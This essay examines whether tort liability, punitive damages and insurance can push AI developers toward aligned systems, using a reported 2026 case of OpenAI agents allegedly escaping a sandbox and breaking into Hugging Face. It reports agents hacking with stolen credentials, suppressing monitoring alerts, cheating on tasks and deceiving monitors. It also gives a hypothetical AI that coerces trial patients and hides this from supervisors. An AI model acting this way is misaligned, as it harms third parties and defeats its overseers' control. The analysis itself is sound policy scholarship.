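# Can liability and professional accountability make AI developers build aligned systems without technical safety requirements?

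## What is an accountability regime, and how does it differ from a technical safety requirement?

A government that wants safer artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad options. It can write technical safety requirements, which are legal rules that prescribe a safety method, a test or a measured level of performance that an AI system must meet. Or it can set up an accountability regime, which is a set of rules that holds someone responsible for outcomes (through damages, or the loss of a license or insurance) and leaves that person to work out how to avoid bad ones. Many dangerous industries are subject to both. For example, a car's brakes must pass a test, and a driver injured by faulty brakes can also sue the manufacturer.

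Some legal scholars and policymakers think that accountability could be the main way to make AI safe. They are mainly concerned with developers, the companies that train AI models, rather than deployers, the businesses and professionals that use them. They hope that developers who have to pay for damage will build aligned systems, meaning systems that behave as their developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or testing them. Alignment is harder to define than a safety feature such as a car's brakes.

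### One break-in and four kinds of rule

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that split a goal into steps and carry them out with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, or sandbox, and got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

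California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. An OpenAI spokesman replied in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

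A legislature that wants to prevent a repeat could prescribe a method. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. A method rule could forbid that, or require developers to train agents in a particular way that discourages them from straying outside a task. The European Union's AI Act already has a rule of this type, which sets a standard for the statistical properties of the data on which developers may train certain AI tools (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). An inspector can check fairly easily whether developers follow a method rule, but someone in government must first know that the method works, which is harder.

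The legislature could instead prescribe a result and leave the method to the developer. A hypothetical rule might allow an agent no more than one escape attempt in 1,000 trial runs inside a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same performance test as any other brake, because a brake has one well-defined job. They doubt that a regulator could specify or monitor all the outputs that matter for a general-purpose model, which has no such job. Real rules often mix method and result. Writers at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, cite Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) for the point that the two are ends of a spectrum. For example, a rule might cap escape attempts and also dictate the monitoring software.

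Coglianese and Crum prefer rules that prescribe a process, which they and other scholars of regulation call management-based. The developer would have to identify the ways its agents could do damage, write procedures to prevent it, keep records and revise the plan as it learned more, perhaps with oversight from an outside auditor. The developer would decide what the plan contains. California alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies before the attack. Under a process rule, such a failure could break the law even if no agent escaped.

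Finally, the legislature could prescribe nothing in advance and make someone pay for the harm afterwards. Hugging Face would total what it spent on finding the intruders and repairing its systems, and a court would make OpenAI reimburse it. No official would have to judge a developer's sandboxes until a case arrived. Expecting to pay is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand, but this economic argument holds only under certain conditions.

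Method rules and performance rules are technical safety requirements, and payment after harm is the clearest form of accountability regime. Process rules fall between the two. An order to write and follow a safety plan doesn't prescribe a safety method, but if the order requires the plan to include a specific test, such as adversarial testing by people who try to make the model misbehave, that part is a technical safety requirement.

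Lawsuits can also blur this distinction. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. According to The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, Florida asked a state court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. Such an order would work much like a technical requirement for one company, even though it came from an accountability regime.

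### The rules about who pays

Most of the law on compensating people for harm is tort law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes it in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* as the law of civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes, punches, trespass and dangerous products. The victim sues, and the usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to put the victim back where they were before the injury.

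The default rule in tort is negligence, which makes a company liable when its failure to take reasonable care harms someone. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, lists four things the victim generally has to show: that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the victim suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the failure caused the injury. The duty does not depend on a contract, so it can protect a bystander like Hugging Face as well as a customer.

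The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person or professional in the defendant's position. Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of the safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). They also look at what others in the industry do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company's failure to take its industry's customary precautions as strong evidence of negligence.

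Liability therefore depends largely on what a developer could have foreseen. California calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", which makes the attack sound less foreseeable.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable precautions. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who tentatively compared the developers to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner meant no harm but knew what the tiger might do. The comparison illustrates negligence well, but the law holds tiger owners strictly liable. Keeping wild animals is one of the standard examples of an abnormally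 dangerous activity, and the owner of an escaped tiger pays even if the cage was securely locked.

If courts classed advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but it would not have to prove that the sandbox was inadequate. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably do this, though they note that courts are generally reluctant to expand the list of such activities.

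Product liability applies to those who make or sell a product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Lawyers often describe it as strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture that partly resembles negligence and varies considerably between American states. Whether it covers AI at all is uncertain because, when they wrote, the few decided cases most commonly held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one.

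Professional malpractice is negligence by someone like a doctor or a lawyer, whose conduct a court compares with that of a competent member of the same profession. A lawyer who files a brief full of precedents that a chatbot made up has probably fallen below that standard, and may face discipline from a licensing body as well as a claim from the client. The lawyer here is the deployer, so malpractice law affects the chatbot's developer only indirectly, through what its professional customers are willing to buy.

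Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $2 million (an invented figure), compensatory damages would cover that loss, and a jury that found OpenAI had recklessly ignored the danger might add several million more in punitive damages. Weil notes that under current American law punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages.

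California's request differs somewhat from all of these. Its claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The money it wants includes civil penalties, which go to public funds. IBTimes UK gives the rate as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported to the state as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by misleading statements, and the state also wants any profits that OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct. Still, a total of that size helps explain why the request for a court order may matter more than the fines.

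### Why an aligned system can be unsafe, and a safe-looking one misaligned

Ordinary product safety concerns whether a product hurts people, while alignment concerns whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend. The two overlap a good deal, but an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to break into a server is evidence of how the model answers one kind of question. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model will do with a hard task, internet access and nobody watching. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own explanation of the Hugging Face attack, which is that models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nobody had asked the agents to break in, but they used hacking as a way to complete their work.

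An aligned system can do harm too. Software that misses a tumor on a scan may have the goal everyone wants it to have but be bad at achieving it. A model that helps a criminal write malicious code is following its user's intentions, though presumably not its developer's. Coglianese and Crum use dogs to distinguish some of the possibilities. One dog bites because its owner trained it to bite, another has a well-meaning owner who trained it poorly, and a third refuses to obey. Only the first is aligned with its owner, whose intentions are bad.

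Three hypothetical cases from van der Merwe and colleagues show that the law does not follow this distinction. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three. Only the bank hacking is clearly a failure of alignment. In the other two, the model did what someone asked, and the developer was careless in containing the worm or in deciding to release the model.

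A court mostly sees injuries. A patient whose tumor was missed can sue, and so can a company whose servers an AI agent damaged. But even injured people may not know the cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login a criminal steals with AI may never learn that AI was involved. In cases of misuse, a court also has to decide whether the developer should have foreseen it, and different states may well answer differently, as they have for gun manufacturers after mass shootings.

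No one can bring an ordinary tort case over hidden misalignment that has not yet appeared in tests or caused harm, because no one has been injured. A state can go somewhat further. California's nuisance claim rests partly on risk, and the attorney general cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts. But the state could cite that behavior only because OpenAI had found and published it.

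Even when an injury is obvious, a court may focus on something other than alignment. Much of California's case concerns the sandbox, the monitoring and what OpenAI told the public. The state also objects to the models themselves, which it says cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. But a developer could address many of the complaints by building a stronger sandbox and monitoring it more closely, even if the agents inside stayed as misaligned as before. The public would probably be safer, but whether that should count as success depends on how long the sandbox contains the agents.

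### The two positions

Weil favors liability partly because it does not require the government to know which steps would make an AI system safe, and he thinks nobody in government currently knows that. He doubts that the leading labs fully know either, but they have most of the expertise, so he wants them to bear the burden of finding out. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it risks has reason to look for the best method available, or to delay a release for six months until a better one is found. Weil objects only to relying entirely on technical rules or letting them displace liability, not to the rules themselves.

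The opposing view is that incentives can reward only what courts, insurers and customers are able to observe. If they cannot tell an aligned model from one that merely looks aligned, the developer is rewarded for appearing aligned. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A company that fears negligence claims may avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks, because the records could later help a plaintiff. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) expect both liability and performance standards to be weak tools for general-purpose AI, because monitoring and enforcement are difficult. So the objection does not by itself favor technical requirements. Paperwork can fail in a similar way, and AI Frontiers' warning about "accountability theatre" concerns procedural compliance, not lawsuits.

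Weil's position would gain support if developers changed how they train their models once they expected to pay more for harm, and if those models then behaved better in situations they could not recognize as tests. Stronger sandboxes and stricter contracts would show that liability changes what developers do, but not that it leads them to build more aligned models. Other industries can also provide evidence, particularly those where injuries fell after liability rose and before regulators had written technical rules.

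Evidence that accountability is not working would include developers who stop looking for problems on their lawyers' advice, test scores that improve while behavior outside the tests stays the same, and insurers who charge careful and careless developers the same premium because they cannot tell them apart. A fall in reported incidents would be weak evidence either way, because developers would report fewer whether they had fixed their models or stopped looking for problems.

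## Why would a developer who must pay for harm make its AI safer without being told how?

A developer collects the revenue from an AI model, but outsiders may bear much of the damage if the model misbehaves. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay it. A developer that had to pay would want to take any precaution that cost less than the damages it avoided, and nobody would have to tell it which ones to take.

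### The economics of care

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), a largely theoretical survey by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, gives the usual formal version of the argument. Applied to AI, the argument describes a developer who spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm worth h, so the expected harm is p(x)h and the total cost to society is x + p(x)h. The best level of care, x*, minimizes that total. Early precautions tend to reduce the risk more than later ones, so the developer should stop when another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

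Under strict liability, the developer pays for its care and also pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is therefore x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so the level of care that is cheapest for the developer is also cheapest for society. The result still holds if x stands for a list of choices, which in AI might include the training data, the tests and the monitoring.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm (all figures here are invented). Extra alignment work would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1%. Expected damages would fall from $50 million to $10 million, so the developer would spend $20 million to save $40 million. It would do the work even if no official had ever heard of the technique. But it would not spend another $15 million to cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, because that would save only $5 million.

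The incentive is weaker if some harms never end in payment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds q, the chance that the victim sues, and y, the defendant's assets. The defendant now minimizes x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}, where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose the developer can afford to pay $1 billion, but only 40% of such harms end in payment. The alignment work then saves it 40% of $40 million, or $16 million, so it won't spend $20 million on the work, even though the work would prevent $40 million of expected harm. With these figures, the developer does the work only if it expects to pay for more than half of the harm.

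### The Hand formula

An American judge made a similar comparison decades before economists formalized it. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

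In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, though he never put numbers into the formula.

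Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. Economists generally compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, whereas Hand's test, taken literally, compares that cost with the whole expected harm. If the alignment work cost $45 million and would prevent $40 million of the $50 million in expected harm, a developer who skipped it would be negligent under Hand's literal test but not under the economists' test.

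At $20 million the work passes both tests, so a court using the formula would find a developer negligent for skipping it. A developer that did the work would owe nothing, even if the remaining 1% risk led to harm. A negligence rule therefore also leads the developer to take the right amount of care, if the court sets the standard correctly. The table shows the developer's expected total cost (care plus damages) under each rule.

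| Rule and share of harms that end in payment | Skips the work | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 100% | $50 million | $30 million |
| Strict liability, 40% | $20 million | $24 million |
| Negligence, 100% | $50 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, 40% | $20 million | $20 million |

When developers don't pay for some harms, negligence can give them a stronger reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Under negligence, doing the work frees the developer from all liability, rather than only making an accident less likely. The developer therefore breaks even at 40%, and at 45% it would do the work under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell makes the same point about defendants who are slightly too poor to pay in full. But the advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution was right and being able to determine afterwards whether the developer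 took it.

### Why leave the method to the developer?

Those are demanding conditions for alignment. Shavell notes that under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm, though it still has to trace the harm to the defendant. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the defendant did. A regulator who writes a technical requirement has to work out the best level of care too, before anything has gone wrong. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects agencies, which know less than the labs, to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

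Methods also change faster than rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues see adaptability as one of tort law's strengths, because a court can judge each case on its merits after the harm, while a regulator has to keep updating its requirements ahead of the technology. Weil is more interested in methods that nobody has found yet, which an agency can't require even though it can make companies adopt practices that already work.

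Weil thinks negligence has much the same weakness, because it would require only well-established precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines a developer that does all the standard testing before a release. If someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous scam, he thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards probably wouldn't hold. Under the strict liability he proposes, the developer would have to pay, which would give it a reason to find better safeguards. He may be underrating negligence, since a jury could well think it unreasonable to rely on safeguards that the company's engineers expected to fail. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives the clearest incentive to go beyond existing rules, but they think negligence can also give one, because courts may hold a company to industry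 standards that no regulation requires.

Some precautions are hard for a court to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't observe and so can't include in the negligence standard. Under strict liability, a driver who prevents a crash by checking the mirror avoids paying damages, whether or not anyone saw the check. Much alignment work is similarly hard to observe. A court can confirm that a developer ran a test, but it would struggle to tell how hard the staff looked for signs that the model was gaming it.

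Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, an argument that Shavell first developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose every release requires the $20 million of alignment work and still carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm, which is $10 million of expected harm. One release would bring in $25 million. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only for the work, so it releases and makes $5 million. Under strict liability, it must also pay for any harm, which raises its expected cost to $30 million, so it cancels the release.

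Weil illustrates the gap in negligence law with a driver who hits someone in a large SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to similarly avoid asking whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood AI system at all. Technical requirements often have the same gap. Shavell notes that a rule may make a factory install smoke scrubbers without limiting how much it produces. A regulator that could refuse to approve a release would have more control over this, but it would need to know which releases were worth the risk.

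### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell asked when society should rely on liability and when on regulation. He thought the answer depended on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

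Frontier developers can misjudge the danger of their own models, even though they know far more than any agency about how those models work. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the companies that deploy most enthusiastically are those that most underestimate the risk. In the example, suppose the developer wrongly believed that the chance of harm was 1% and that the alignment work would cut it to 0.2%. It would expect the work to save only $8 million and would skip it, even if it were certain that it would have to pay for any harm. Shavell finds that regulation could correct for companies taking too little care when the regulator knows something about the risk that they don't. An AI regulator would first have to acquire such knowledge, perhaps by comparing several developers' models or collecting reports of incidents.

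A large developer could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, but it could not pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm lies in such disasters, so he wants punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Without punitive damages or something similar, developers' limited ability to pay favors regulation over liability.

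The chance of escaping suit depends on the type of harm. If an AI agent attacks a company's servers, the company has a motive to investigate and often the means. Weil expects harm from AI to be easier to trace than climate damage, which no one can link to a particular emission of carbon dioxide. But damage spread thinly over many people in several states may never reach a court, and Weil accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference by AI. Victims who don't know they were harmed can't sue either. Shavell gives the example of people exposed to an invisible, odorless carcinogen, and thinks the state would often be the better enforcer in such cases. For harms like these, developers might pay in fewer than 40% of cases.

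Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors may have to check everybody. This advantage is probably smaller for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect and a single lawsuit could be very expensive. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort claims can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that many of the leading experts a court would rely on have close ties to the companies. Regulation can also be cheap when compliance is easy to see, as with Shavell's example of the height of a smokestack, but nobody can check a model's alignment that way.

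In the 1984 article, Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects. Frontier AI could produce both kinds of harm. In Shavell's formal model, using the two systems together is generally best in such cases. The government sets a minimum standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability, and the prospect of paying damages leads the riskier companies to exceed it. Liability adds nothing if suits are very unlikely or the companies have very few assets.

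His formal model is less helpful for alignment than this suggests, because the regulator in it knows how much each level of care reduces the chance of an accident. The only thing the regulator doesn't know is how much harm each company could do. An AI regulator would be unsure about both, so even the minimum standard would be hard to set.

### Centerpiece or gap-filler

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should fill the gap until the government regulates frontier AI and supplement the rules after that. If they had to choose only one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied in August that liability should be the centerpiece, with other policies covering what it misses. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would present liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

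Weil also considers making developers pay for risk through a tax. A government can tax carbon because it has a reasonable estimate of the damage each ton does. It has no such estimate for a particular decision by an AI lab, so Weil prefers to make the lab pay after harm occurs. The punitive damages he proposes would still require a jury to estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil admits this is difficult, but he points out that a regulator must make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system's dangers.

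Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could discourage useful innovation. The canceled release, for example, would have brought the developer $25 million at a full cost of $30 million. If it would also have given the public $15 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, society would have come out $10 million ahead. Weil would subsidize the kinds of AI development that produce such benefits. Excusing every developer from paying for harm would be a badly targeted subsidy, since it would also help those whose products benefit only their customers. Targeted subsidies are sound in principle, but the government would have to identify the valuable work, and Weil doubts its ability to make comparable judgments about safety.

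Another objection is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that these mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, so firms avoid socially useful activity. When society gains more from an activity than the firm does, they think it may be better for the government to set safety standards in advance. In some situations they would exempt firms that comply from all liability. Weil would reply that strict liability removes one source of error, because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care meant in a highly technical setting. The court could still be wrong about who caused the harm or how large it was.

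Weil largely agrees with two of the criticisms made by van der Merwe and colleagues, that courts may develop the law too slowly and that some developers may irrationally ignore the risk of being sued. He wants legislatures to settle the liability rules in advance, because the expectation of paying is what changes a company's decisions. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required amount would rise as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

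Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It seems closer to regulation than that phrase suggests, because the developer would need an insurer's or investor's agreement before a release, much as it would need an agency's under a licensing system. He also thinks some direct regulation of open-source models may be warranted, as well as rules and government support to protect frontier labs from hacking by foreign states.

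So Weil and his opponents expect to use both tools, and they disagree mainly about who should decide when a system is safe enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues want the government to require certain precautions from every company that develops sufficiently powerful models, whatever the company thinks of its own risks. Weil would leave most of that decision to people who stand to lose money if they get it wrong. His approach is more attractive if the government doesn't know which precautions work, but less so if developers and insurers don't know either.

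### Research that helps rivals

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists several problems that liability can't solve, starting with the funding of safety research. If one lab discovers a better way to align its models, another lab can adopt the idea without using it up. The first lab will also find it hard to use the idea without revealing it. Economists call something with these two properties a public good, and markets generally supply too little of it.

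Suppose five developers face the same risk, and a new alignment method would save each of them $40 million in expected damages. Inventing the method would cost $100 million and save them $200 million in total, so the research is worth doing. But no developer would spend $100 million alone to save itself $40 million, even if courts made every developer pay for all the harm it caused. They could share the cost, but each would be better off if the other four paid.

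This weakens Weil's argument that strict liability would make developers look for new methods. They would look, but each would spend only up to what a new method was worth to itself. The incentive should be stronger for applying existing methods to a developer's own model, because the developer keeps most of the benefit. A developer might also try to keep a discovery secret so that only its rivals went on paying damages. Success would give it more reason to invest, but would leave its rivals' models more dangerous than they needed to be.

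Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies, along with continued private philanthropy. A prize pays only for results, so its funder doesn't have to judge which research is promising, as a grant-maker does. But someone would have to define the winning result in advance, and for alignment that would be almost as hard as writing a technical requirement.

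## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Even a court that makes no mistakes can collect only what a developer owns, plus whatever its insurer will pay. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full award judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the prospect of bankruptcy makes such a defendant less careful beforehand. Someone with $30,000 will treat a potential $100,000 liability just like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

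### Damages that the developer will never pay

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm (all figures here are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so it expects to pay 0.1% of that, or $100 million, and the victims would bear the other $900 million. A $300 million precaution that halved the chance of the disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm, well over what it costs. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

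Strict liability would give the developer enough incentive only if it had at least $600 billion to lose. Under negligence, which gives a stronger incentive to defendants who can't pay in full, $300 billion would be enough, but that is still three times what the developer has.

The developer also has no financial reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it. A safeguard that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would prevent $800 million of expected harm but save the developer nothing. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

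Shavell adds that judgment-proof defendants take up too many risky activities. If the release would earn $500 million before any damages, the developer would go ahead because it expects to pay only $100 million, even though the expected harm is twice the profit.

Insurance could pay for harm that the developer can't, but the developer has little reason to buy it. Full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the developer would never have paid for itself. A government could make cover compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to encourage care only when insurers can observe how much care is taken. No insurer is likely to cover the whole $1 trillion, either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the standard conditions for insuring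 anything, and Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He uses the term "uninsurable risk" for harm that neither the developer nor any insurer could pay for.

Shavell considered several other remedies, none of which works well here. The government could require a minimum level of assets, but few developers, if any, have $1 trillion, and the rule would also exclude a smaller developer willing to pay the full $1 billion of expected harm. Courts could make a parent company or shareholders pay. That helps if they have their own money at stake and some control over the developer, but companies can move dangerous work into thinly funded subsidiaries, a tactic economists have looked for in hazardous industries. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no more money to lose, but prison is costly for society. Direct safety regulation can work even when the developer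 lacks assets, but only if the regulator knows what to require.

This assumes that a developer cares only about money. The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, but Weil thinks their private loss is orders of magnitude smaller than the world's. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world might look acceptable to a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that many people put the risk from AI development as a whole above 10%. If they are right, a developer who understood the danger would already have strong reasons to avoid it, and the main problem might be developers who don't believe in it. Weil accepts that damages alone would have little effect on such developers, and he relies on insurers to be more cautious.

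### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes collecting the missing $900 million in cases where the developer can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill. The system is misaligned, but it has harmed a hundred people rather than a million. Weil would let the patients recover punitive damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked.

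In the running example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model will cause a smaller incident of this type. For the developer to expect to pay the missing $900 million, punitive damages for the incident must be $900 million divided by 5%, or $18 billion, on top of ordinary damages. A developer with $100 billion could pay that. If the $300 million precaution halves the chance of both the small incident and the catastrophe, it saves the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages plus the original $50 million. The total, $500 million, equals society's gain and exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the developer takes the precaution.

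Weil's example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* leaves out part of this calculation. In it, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the release carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion of expected harm. He would therefore give each patient $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion. That total is right only if an incident like the trial was certain to happen. If the chance was 5%, the developer would have expected to pay just $100 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total award should have been $40 billion.

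The formula that Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation ($900 million in the running example). C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If a small incident would do $10 million of harm and has a 5% chance of happening, C<sub>T</sub> is $500,000. If the incident happens, the plaintiffs' combined loss is $10 million, which is 20 times C<sub>T</sub>, so the punitive damages total 20 times $900 million, or $18 billion. But Weil also suggests that a court could estimate C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave out the 5%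 chance again and reduce the award to $900 million.

The last fraction contains elasticities, which measure how far preventing a compensable harm also reduces the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

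### When the developer fixes only the small accidents

The elasticities are meant to address a weakness that Weil acknowledges. He told AXRP that he worries about "Goodharting", which means improving a measure without improving what it was supposed to track. A developer might "iron out" the incidents that lead to lawsuits but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged.

Suppose a different precaution, such as a filter that blocks the particular tricks an AI agent has used before, halves the chance of the small incident but does nothing about the catastrophe. If the award stays at $18 billion per incident, the filter saves the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer would pay up to that much for it. The developer would pay only $50 million for a precaution that halved the chance of the catastrophe but did nothing about the small incident.

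A court that applied Weil's formula exactly would avoid this. After the filter, the chance of a small incident is 2.5%, so the award would rise to $36 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $900 million. The table shows the developer's savings under each approach, ignoring ordinary damages for the small incidents.

| What the precaution halves | No punitive damages | Fixed award of $18 billion | Award recalculated for the new risks |
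|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Small incidents only | Nothing | $450 million | Nothing |
| Catastrophe only | $50 million | $50 million | $500 million |

Recalculating the award stops working once the award exceeds what the developer owns. If the chance of a small incident falls below 0.9%, the award needed to cover the missing $900 million is more than $100 billion. A developer that cut the chance from 5% to 0.5% would face an award of $180 billion but could pay at most $100 billion. Its expected payment would fall from $900 million to $500 million, with no change in the risk of catastrophe. If it eliminated small incidents entirely, it would save the whole $900 million.

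The elasticities shift damages toward the incidents that matter more. Suppose half of the small incidents are break-ins by AI agents, with an elasticity of 1, and half are cases of dangerous medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2, and both types do equal harm. If the average elasticity of 0.6 were applied to both, the developer would pay $18 billion in punitive damages for each incident. With separate elasticities, it would pay $30 billion for each break-in and $6 billion for each case of bad advice. It would then gain much less from preventing bad advice than from preventing break-ins, which seems right.

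But the formula uses the ratio of one incident's elasticity to the average. If all the small incidents have an elasticity of 0.2, the ratio is 1 for each of them and the award stays at $18 billion. The weighting therefore doesn't help when every type of small incident is only loosely connected to the catastrophe. The extreme case would be a model with hidden misalignment that behaved well until it had a chance to do enormous damage.

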